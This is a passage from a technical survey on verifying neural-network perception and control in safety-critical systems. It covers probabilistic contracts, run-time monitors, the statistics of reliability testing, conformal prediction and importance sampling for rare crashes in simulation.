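Engineers can also write separate contracts for the perception system and the controller. If the perception system guarantees *G*₁ under the assumption *A*₁, and the controller guarantees *G*₂ under *A*₂, the assume-guarantee rule is

if *G*₁ implies *A*₂, then *A*₁ implies *G*₂

For example, if the perception system measures the distance to the car ahead to within 2 metres in dry weather, and the controller avoids a collision whenever the measurement is that accurate, then the car avoids a collision in dry weather. In a closed loop, the controller's actions also affect what the camera sees next, so the proof has to move forward in time, with each guarantee relying only on what has been true up to that moment.

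After retraining the network, engineers need to recheck only the network's contract. But an ordinary contract either holds or fails. Watson and colleagues object that if perception sometimes breaks its contract, as TaxiNet would, the rule gives no estimate of how dangerous the system is.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, attach probabilities to contracts. Their tool accepts three kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove a contract in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They can test it in simulation, in scenes drawn from a probability distribution, or they can simply assume it, for instance because a manufacturer guarantees it. Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound *p* on the probability that the contract holds and a confidence *c* in that bound. If two contracts must both hold, the tool combines them as

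*p* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1,  *c* = *c*₁ · *c*₂

Bounds of 0.99 and 0.98 therefore combine to 0.97. The formula for *p* holds even if the two failures are related, because in the worst case they never coincide, so their probabilities add. The formula for *c* holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a camera with a learned component and no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both within 2 metres of the truth, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, because it either equals one of their readings or lies between them. A proof therefore covers the 35 percent of scenes in which both guarantees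 apply, and only the rest need simulation. Vin and colleagues also proved that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short, and assumed that full braking slows the car sufficiently with a probability of at least 99 percent.

| System | Share of scenes covered by proof | Bound with contracts | Bound from testing the whole system | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 94.59% | 91.55% | 99.8% |
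| Drone flying along a wall | 53% | 99.81% | 99.61% | 99.9% |

Both methods had eight hours of simulation. Skipping 53 percent of the simulations allows roughly twice as many tests, which is about enough to explain the drone's improvement. For braking, skipping 35 percent allows only about one and a half times as many tests, yet the version with contracts did better in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours. Part of that difference must come from what the two methods count as a pass. The proof counts every scene in the skipped 35 percent as a success because of the manufacturers' guarantees, so an incorrect guarantee would inflate the bound.

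The examples also contain no neural network. Vin and colleagues simulated the camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance, which is much milder than the errors in the TaxiNet tables. They say that their guarantees apply to the simulated system, and they leave the difference from the real world to future work. Still, the method does not depend on how the camera works, and it makes every assumption explicit. Using it may also be starting to take less work. People took a long time to write the Lean proofs for the braking system, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks each proof against a statement that the tool derives from the contract, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof.

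### Checking whether the model still fits

All of these guarantees depend on data from one environment. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure whether a guarantee still applies in another. They replace each probability in the Markov model with a range wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen confidence. A model checker finds the lowest probability of success possible within these ranges. Then they collect data in the new environment, update a prior belief about the error rates there, and calculate how likely the new rates are to fall within the old ranges. They can then state, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system succeeds in the new environment with a probability of at least 1 − β.

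Wider ranges are more likely to fit the new environment, but they also include worse cases, which lowers the guaranteed probability of success.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a point whose position it could only estimate. The guaranteed probability of success from the far corner was 69 percent, although the agent succeeded in every recorded run when the noise matched training. Peper and colleagues then added a constant offset to the estimates in ten environments, which cut the success rate to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent. Confidence that the model still applied fell to zero in all ten, compared with 65 to 78 percent in four environments without an offset. This clear separation was shown only for large shifts. The researchers left out smaller offsets, which engineers would most easily miss, because they could not conclusively label those environments as inside or outside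 the model.

The reported confidence is also the median over all states in the model, so half of the states may fit less well. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with little data would otherwise lower the figure. That choice is worrying for a safety argument, since accidents may start in rarely visited states.

Their second experiment uses the underpowered car on a hill from the previous section, but a vision network now estimates the car's position from noisy images. They report a success probability of at least 99.91 percent from two starting points. From the farther one, the car is already at top speed and only about four steps from the goal, with 200 steps allowed. The models also get large quickly, with about 23,000 transitions for a car that has just two state variables.

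### Run-time monitors

Engineers do not need to prove anything about a network if a run-time monitor can stop it from causing harm. In the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, the system falls back on a simple, verified controller. A shield, such as the braking filter in ScenicProver, instead corrects individual commands.

The proof then concerns the fallback and the moment of switching. Suppose the fallback is full braking for a stationary obstacle. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

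*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. If the monitor always switches before an obstacle is within 35 metres, the car stops in time no matter what the network was doing, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. But they have to justify the assumed deceleration. On a slippery road that allows only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 77 metres, and a monitor set for 35 will switch too late. Setting it for 77 all the time would make the car brake for obstacles that the network could have steered around comfortably.

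For some systems, stopping or switching off is not always a safe fallback. A car can stop, but doing so in a fast motorway lane or on a railway crossing is unsafe. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and switching off an infusion pump can harm a patient who depends on the drug. In these cases the fallback has to continue at least part of the task, and it may need the same perception as the controller it replaces.

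That dependence is the more common weakness. The Lean proof in ScenicProver shows that the car brakes when the *measured* distance is too short. If the monitor gets its distances from the pedestrian detector and the detector misses someone, the monitor does not trigger the brakes. A separate sensor helps, but less than multiplying the two sensors' overall miss rates suggests. For example, if a camera and a laser scanner each miss 40 percent of obstacles in heavy snow and none otherwise, and heavy snow makes up 2 percent of driving, each misses 0.8 percent of obstacles overall. If the misses were independent across all driving, both sensors would miss the same obstacle 0.0064 percent of the time. Even if they are independent within the snow, the actual figure is 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32 percent, 50 times higher.

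### Foundation models in physical systems

Foundation models are large networks, such as language models, that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. Engineers are starting to put them into vehicles, robots and laboratories. The National Academies judge that it is "not feasible to scale existing verification methods" to give meaningful safety guarantees for these models. Size is only part of the difficulty. A language model also accepts any text, and its designers can't list its tasks in advance, whereas a collision-avoidance network has five inputs and one task.

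Zheng and colleagues propose building the system so that its safety does not depend on the foundation model. The model would interpret camera images, suggest plans or draft specifications, but would not control the machine directly. Its output would go into an explicit description of objects, positions and relations in the scene, which ordinary software can check. A "pedestrian" label, for example, would come with the place and time it applies to, its uncertainty, and the conditions under which the estimate is reliable. When those conditions fail, the component would have to report "unknown". Contracts, tests and a Simplex-style monitor would all refer to this description.

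This makes requirements such as "keep 2 metres from any pedestrian" checkable again. The description can still be wrong, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and distribution shift carry over into it. Their paper is a research agenda, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the problem such a boundary would solve. Such a boundary also rules out a design that some developers want, in which one model turns images and instructions directly into movements.

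*Safe-SDL* (2026) applies a similar idea to automated laboratories, where a language model plans experiments and robots carry them out. A filter compares each command with a barrier condition and makes the smallest change that satisfies it. Suppose a reactor must stay below 80 °C and the planner sets the heating rate *u* directly. With a constant of 0.1 per minute, the condition is

*u* ≤ 0.1 · (80 − *T*)

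At 70 °C the filter allows at most 1 degree per minute. It reduces a planned rate of 3 to 1 and leaves a rate of 0.5 unchanged. The limit tightens as the temperature rises, so the reactor never passes 80 °C, provided the filter measures and corrects continuously. If it sets the rate to 1 degree per minute at 70 °C and next checks after 15 minutes, the reactor will have reached 85 °C. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a procedure that reserves the equipment, simulates each operation, checks the simulated result against the limits, and only then lets the robot proceed. How well this procedure protects the reactor depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

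### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this kind of reasoning to powerful AI systems in general. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. In the emergency-braking example, the simulator roughly corresponds to the world model, the minimum distance to the safety specification, and ScenicProver to the verifier.

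Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about a model is not a guarantee about the world. A model of a car's brakes may be accurate enough for the proof to be useful. But for the dangers that most concern people who work on advanced AI, such as engineered diseases, he argued that nobody has an accurate enough model or could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one. "Cause no serious harm" is also even harder to write as a formal specification than "detect every pedestrian".

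Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model. They answer that the model can give probabilities or ranges, as the Markov models above do, instead of exact predictions, and that it can err on the side of caution. They also describe weaker and stronger versions of each part, so that a partial guarantee still counts as progress. This is a reasonable answer for a system with a narrow task and known physics. For a general-purpose system, cautious ranges may have to be so wide that the verifier rejects almost every useful action, and no one has yet demonstrated otherwise. Faster proof-writing by AI does not remove this obstacle. In the drone example, Claude Code needed only minutes for the proofs, but they assumed sensor accuracies that someone would still have to measure.

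## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate

The TaxiNet models depend on error counts, and a few thousand images provide only weak evidence about rare errors. A short calculation, which underlies most statistical claims about safety, shows how weak that evidence is.

Suppose testers draw *n* situations independently from the operational profile, and the system fails in each with probability *p*. It then passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, the testers need so many tests that a system this bad would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

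(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,  so  *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, the number of failure-free tests needed for 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* is about 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. A limit of *p* = 0.001 takes 2,995 tests without a failure. The probability that the system meets the limit also depends on how likely it was to meet it before testing, so passing these tests does not by itself make that probability 95 percent.

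To be likely to pass, a system has to be much better than the claim. One with a failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, would get through 2,995 tests without a failure only 22 percent of the time. At 0.0001 it would do so 74 percent of the time. Testers can instead plan for a longer test and accept one failure. The condition is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n*·*p*·(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

which requires about 4.7/*p* tests, or roughly 4,740 for *p* = 0.001. They have to decide this in advance. If they plan for 2,995 tests and extend the series to 4,740 only after seeing a failure, a system with *p* = 0.001 gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 percent.

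### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, testing is counted in hours of operation instead of number of tests. Demonstrating the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours therefore requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single unit about 342,000 years. The target is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

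In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten the testing. Running many copies at once helps too little. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure. Running the software faster than real time works for some slow systems. If a system with the same failure rate received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, one copy would produce a failure in 1.3 years on average. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's speed, which leaves little room to speed up testing. Engineers can also make dangerous situations more frequent in simulation and correct for the added frequency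 afterwards, as the next section explains.

Another idea is to repair each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. In data that Butler and Finelli used, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent errors show up early, so the remaining faults cause errors only rarely. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

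Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, a system that handles one input a second fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and several teams get them wrong. Networks trained on the same images probably share errors for a similar reason. Testing can't rule out shared failures at very low rates, because versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably show no joint failure in 100 years of testing.

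Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by considering an observer with no prior opinion about a system's reliability. After seeing the system run for *t* hours without a failure, this observer should give it a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without one. Even odds of a billion more failure-free hours therefore require observing a billion failure-free hours first.

Standards differ in how they treat failure rates for software. Aviation guidance sets no numerical rate because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating one. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Draft guidance for British nuclear plants in 1991 did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical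 software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests, which is often feasible. Separate safety equipment has to provide any protection needed beyond that.

Later readers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a universal limit of this kind. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they replied that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do.

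### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the same statistics to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

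| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

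The last row is for cars that really are 20 percent better, tested for long enough to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. Demonstrating a 5 percent improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Studies of crash rates in service rely on injuries because evidence about them accumulates about 70 times as fast as evidence about deaths. However, a car could cause fewer minor injuries than human drivers and still cause more deaths.

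*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which come from the zero-failure formula, and it probably matters little for Kalra and Paddock's larger figures. They use the approximation only above 30 deaths. A fleet 20 percent better than human drivers would have about 43 expected deaths over 5 billion miles, the figure that the objection cites.

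A more serious difficulty is that human failure rates change over time and may be underreported. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and against the older rate 173 million miles would have been enough. One study they cite suggests that 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes go unreported.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

These calculations ignore what engineers know before testing starts. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but the usual method requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a limited statement about the failure rate. The method considers every prior distribution consistent with that statement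 and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose a proof makes engineers 90 percent confident that a component never fails. They hold back the other 10 percent because the proof tool, the specification or the model of the surroundings may be wrong. The least favourable prior puts all of that 10 percent just above the limit *p*, where a faulty component has the best chance of passing the tests. With a prior confidence of *θ*, the confidence after *n* tests without a failure is at least

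*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

The table shows how many tests bring this to 95 percent for *p* = 0.001.

| Confidence before testing | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 80% | 1,558 |
| 90% | 747 |
| 95% | 0 |

Engineers can also begin testing with some confidence that the failure rate is very low, without claiming it is zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies this approach to road safety. If engineers are already 90 percent confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, the distance it must drive without a death falls from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to about 76 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make road testing feasible when confidence is already fairly high.

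One objection is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Engineers who start with 95 percent confidence need no tests, while those who start at 50 percent save less than 2 percent of the 2,995 tests. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point in 1993. In the simplest version of their model, an observer's prior opinion counts as *b* hours of failure-free running. After *t* hours of actual testing without a failure, the median time to the next failure is *b* + *t*. To claim a median of a million hours after testing for a thousand, the observer must start with *b* = 999,000.

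Engineers also need prior confidence in a lower failure probability than the one they want to claim. If they are confident only that the failure probability is at most *p*, the least favourable prior puts the good systems exactly at *p* and the bad ones just above it, and no amount of testing can distinguish them. If they were confident that the failure probability is zero, a single failure refutes this and removes all the support it gave the claim.

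Conservative Bayesian inference makes the prior assumption explicit, so other people can challenge it. A past record could support the prior. If ten similar products have all met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 percent. But developers seldom have such records, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Bensalem and colleagues consider even the possibility of a perfect neural network implausible. The method therefore seems better suited to a simple braking monitor, with logic that engineers can prove correct, than to the pedestrian detector it checks.

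### What the number of tests assumes

The 3/*p* rule holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose 2,995 images come from 30 drives, and the images from each drive are so alike that the network gets them all right or all wrong. There are then only 30 independent tests, which support a failure probability below 9.5 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

Partial dependence between tests also affects how many are needed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes this dependence with a second probability, Λ, that a test fails when the previous one failed. If Λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. A system that fails one test in 1,000 then starts a new run of failures about once in 10,000 tests, so testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure to support the same claim.

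Testers also have to know the operational profile. If low sun makes up 1 percent of the tests, 2,995 clean tests include only about 30 in low sun, and the network could still fail in up to 10 percent of low-sun situations. In a place where low sun makes up 20 percent of driving, the overall failure probability could be 2 percent, 20 times the claimed limit. In general, if no situation is more than *r* times as common in use as it was in the tests, the limit grows by a factor of at most *r*. The tests give no limit for a profile that includes a situation they left out.

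Developers of self-driving cars probably break the assumption that the software stays the same more often than any other, because they keep updating it. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes, tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. If a version drives its 6 million miles without a death, that supports a claim of fewer than 50 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 46 times the human rate, however many miles earlier versions drove.

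Repairs usually improve software, but Littlewood and Strigini call the possible harm from a bad repair "unbounded". They cite evidence that in some large, old systems a repair was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining a network can change all its weights, so there is even less reason to apply all the evidence from earlier tests to the retrained network.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) fitted models of improving reliability to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's self-driving cars, which were updated throughout. It recommends using such models, with checks on their accuracy, to help plan tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* agrees that such models cannot replace testing each version on the road, because reliability can get worse even when the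 overall trend is upward.

A person or program also has to judge whether each test was a failure. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, testers need twice as many clean tests to support the same claimed failure rate, and if it misses 90 percent they need ten times as many. If the judge always misses one type of failure, as when a labeller overlooks the same distant pedestrians as the network, the tests can't put an upper limit on how often that type happens. In road tests, when a safety driver takes over, developers have to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed, so the failure count is partly a prediction.

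Butler and Finelli noted that judging an output can take longer than producing it. Computers have since made it easy to run very large numbers of simulated tests, and Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 2011 that doubts about whether the outputs are judged correctly and whether the test equipment works then matter more than the number of tests. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the equipment is broken so that every system passes. If a system is equally likely to be good or bad before testing, even an unlimited number of passed tests cannot raise confidence that it is good above about 99 percent.

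### Conformal prediction

Another statistical method, conformal prediction, adds a margin to each of a network's outputs. For a classifier, the result is a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent, and for a numerical estimate it is an interval. In an example from the National Academies, the prediction sets for three increasingly difficult photographs of a fox squirrel all include the label "fox squirrel".

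Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line. Engineers set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training, run the network on them and sort the errors by size. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 metres, they give every later estimate a margin of plus or minus 0.8 metres. The error on a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it is within 0.8 metres with probability at least 990/1,000, or 99 percent. This holds for a network of any size and for any distribution of errors. It requires only that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally likely, which is true if they are independent samples from the same distribution.

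Calibration, like testing, needs very large samples to support very small error rates. Guaranteeing that a network misses at most one image in a billion takes about a billion calibration images. A 99 percent guarantee still allows about 360 misses an hour if the network processes ten images a second.

The 99 percent is also an average over all the sets of 999 images that the engineers could have collected, and over the conditions in which the images are taken. For nine sets in ten, the true coverage lies between about 98.4 and 99.5 percent. If 5 percent of images are dark, the intervals could contain the true distance in 99.9 percent of bright images and only 82 percent of dark ones, and the overall figure would still be 99 percent. If half of the images were dark, coverage would fall to 91 percent, and the intervals would miss the true distance nine times as often. The proof would not cover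 this case, because it depends on the new images coming from the same distribution as the old ones.

Engineers who know the new mix can correct for it by giving each dark calibration image more weight. This restores the guarantee if dark images still look the way they did before, though about 50 images would then carry half the weight. If the engineers don't know the mix, they can adjust the interval during operation, for example by widening it by 9.9 centimetres after every miss and narrowing it by 0.1 centimetres after every hit. The width can stay steady only if hits outnumber misses by 99 to 1. As long as the errors have an upper limit, the long-run share of misses therefore approaches 1 percent however the weather changes, although many of those misses could occur together in the first minutes of a snowstorm.

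This adjustment also requires learning the right answer soon afterwards. The National Academies note that this is possible when predicting where cars and pedestrians will go, since their actual paths are known within seconds. It would not work for a scan if doctors learned only months later whether they had missed a tumour.

Peper and colleagues (2025) use a Bayesian calculation, not conformal prediction, to check a guarantee in a new environment. They chose it because a standard statistical test would only detect that the two environments differ. The calculation gives the probability that the old model still covers the new environment, which must be multiplied by the probability in the guarantee. If the model has a 70 percent probability of covering the new environment, and guarantees success with a probability of 99 percent when it does, the overall guarantee is only 0.7 × 0.99, or about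 69 percent.

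## Designing tests in simulation

Testers can make dangerous situations far more common in a simulator than they are on the road, which is the main way to avoid the enormous test distances described in the previous section. Simulated tests need different designs for finding failures, estimating how often failures occur, and comparing two versions of a system.

| Purpose | What to vary | What to measure | Runs needed | What to fix in advance |
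|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find failures | Anything that could plausibly happen, chosen by a search | How close each run comes to failure, and how likely the run is | As many as the budget allows | Definition of failure, limits on what is plausible, budget |
| Estimate a rate | Situations drawn at random from a known distribution | Which runs fail, and how much each failure counts | Enough for about 100 failures, for a 10% error | Distribution, software version, stopping rule |
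| Compare two versions | The same situations for both versions | Runs in which only one version fails | Depends on how often the versions disagree | Situations, random seeds, smallest difference that matters |

### Searching for failures

Falsification is a search for a run that violates the specification. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian. Testers define a margin, which is the smallest distance during the run minus 2 metres, so a negative margin is a failure. The search then goes as follows:

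1. Choose starting values, such as the pedestrian's speed and the moment when the pedestrian steps out.
2. Run the simulator and calculate the margin.
3. Change the values, run it again, and keep changes that reduce the margin.
4. Stop when the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

The search uses only the simulator's outputs, so the car can contain a neural network of any size. But the search can get stuck adjusting a scene in which the margin never falls below half a metre, while a collision is possible in a quite different scene.

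A search for the smallest margin also tends to find failures that no system could prevent, such as an oncoming car swerving into the lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure instead. In their method, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a turn by another aircraft, and receives these rewards:

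- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −*d* if it ends without one, where *d* is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other
- log *p*(*x*) at each earlier step, where *p*(*x*) is the probability (or probability density) of the disturbance *x*

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest. Two disturbances with probability 0.1 each together lower the score by 4.6 points, and a single one with probability 0.001 lowers it by 6.9, so the algorithm favors the pair.

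Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They had only a compiled program and could not read its internal state, so their algorithm controls the simulator through seeds, the numbers that start its random number generator. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same run, the algorithm can return to any moment by replaying them. It builds a tree of seeds. In each run, it follows seeds with high average rewards, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, then adds a new seed and finishes the run at random. It then updates the average reward of every seed along the path.

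### Near-collisions between aircraft

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions from a model based on US radar data and searched from each using 2,000 runs. The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of them. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so the pilot began the advised climb from below the other aircraft. Others occurred only when a pilot first manoeuvred against the advice, or suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. The system could prevent some of these by intervening earlier, but it would also give more unnecessary alerts.

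When three aircraft converged on one point, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starts. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and then the same advised climb rate, so following the advice did not separate them. The developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it.

The 18 percent is the share of starting positions from which 2,000 runs, steered towards danger, produced at least one near-collision. A later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 0.017 percent in a set of nearly 6 million simulated encounters. The 18 percent is not a failure rate, because it rises when the search gets more computing time, even though the system is no less safe. The number of failures found per hour depends on the search in the same way. Vin and colleagues note that testers have to sample from an explicit model of the environment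 to get a failure rate.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. For the other 82 starts, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. Random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions from any start, so the search is clearly better than chance. But that doesn't establish how many failures it misses.

### Estimating rare failure rates

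The simplest way to estimate a failure probability *p* is to draw *n* situations from the operational profile and count the failures. The relative error of the estimate is about

1/√(*n*·*p*)

Estimating a crash probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 percent takes 100 million runs, which produce about 100 crashes. If there are no crashes, the 3/*p* rule from the previous section gives an upper limit on the crash probability.

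Importance sampling makes crashes more common and then corrects for it. If a situation *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in real driving and testers draw it with probability *q*(*x*), they count each crash as *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a crash:

estimate = (1/*n*) · Σ *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), summed over the runs that crash

Suppose the only dangerous event is another car cutting in sharply. This happens in one drive in 20,000, and 2 percent of these cut-ins cause a crash, so the crash probability is one in a million. Testers put a cut-in into half of the simulated runs. Crashes then occur in 1 percent of runs, and each has a weight of (1/20,000)/(1/2) = 1/10,000. The weighted average is still 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. Each run contributes 1/10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.95 times the average. A 10 percent relative error therefore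 requires 9.95²/0.1², or about 9,900 runs. These runs contain about 99 crashes, almost as many as in the 100 million plain runs.

This works only if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every situation that can cause a crash. Suppose crashes into stalled lorries add another one in a million to the crash rate, but the scheme never simulates a stalled lorry. The estimate will settle at half the true rate, with a narrow error range that gives no sign of the missing crashes.

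A scheme that almost never samples a dangerous region is nearly as bad. If it simulates the lorry crash in one run in 10 million, a tenth as often as the crash really occurs, each crash has a weight of 10. In 9,900 runs the testers have about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing one. They will probably miss it and report half the true rate. If they do see one, it adds 10/9,900, or about one in a thousand, to the estimate. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that importance sampling may not converge to an accurate value when testers can do only a few runs.

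The weights also depend on *P*. If sharp cut-ins really happen in one drive in 10,000, the true crash probability is twice the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error.

### Training traffic to cause crashes

In realistic traffic, each run involves many decisions by many drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. This product can vary widely from run to run. If the ratio at each step has an average of 1 and a mean square of 1.2, the mean square of the product after 50 independent steps is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. This is why importance sampling had worked mostly on short scenes with few vehicles.

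Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, avoid most of this growth by changing the behaviour of only one simulated vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. At those moments, a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle most dangerous to the test car makes a hostile manoeuvre. The simulated vehicles otherwise behave as in recorded driving, so all other ratios stay at 1. Training such a network is difficult because nearly all driving is uneventful, so they removed uneventful moments from the training data. In a preparatory experiment, this meant dropping 99.3 percent of the time steps, and training made no progress without it.

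They then counted the runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, at 90 percent confidence.

| Setting | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m (simulated) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km (simulated) | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout (simulated) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
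| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre highway, the trained traffic raised the raw crash rate from 0.16 per million runs to 0.32 percent, a factor of 20,000. The speed-up was only a tenth of that because the weights differ between crashes, so the trained traffic needed about 290 crashes to reach the precision that plain sampling reaches with about 30. The speed-up also does not count the runs used for training.

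Feng and colleagues checked their weighted simulation results against 234 million plain simulations of this highway, and the two agreed on the rate, types and severity of crashes. The comparison also showed that when they trained the network on data from its own current behaviour, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A developer who could not run the plain simulations would not have had this warning.

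The track results lack this check because nobody can drive a real car through 25 million plain runs. The car was a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, and it drove on the tracks among simulated vehicles. With only 117 or 156 runs, the tests could easily miss a rare type of crash with a large weight, which would make the calculated error range too narrow. The tests cover how the car responds to other traffic on different roads, but Feng and colleagues did not vary the weather, so the results give little evidence about a camera's errors in rain.

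Later papers return to some of these difficulties. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) again describes the variance of importance sampling in complex scenes as a severe obstacle. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the method by adapting the traffic to the car under test. The most useful thing an independent group could do is repeat the track experiments with several times as many runs.

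### Comparing two versions

Developers who want to know whether an update made a system safer don't need to know either version's exact failure rate. They can run both versions on the same situations and look only at those where the results differ. If *b* is the share in which only the old version fails, and *c* the share in which only the new one does, they need about

*n* = 7.8 · (*b* + *c*)/(*b* − *c*)²

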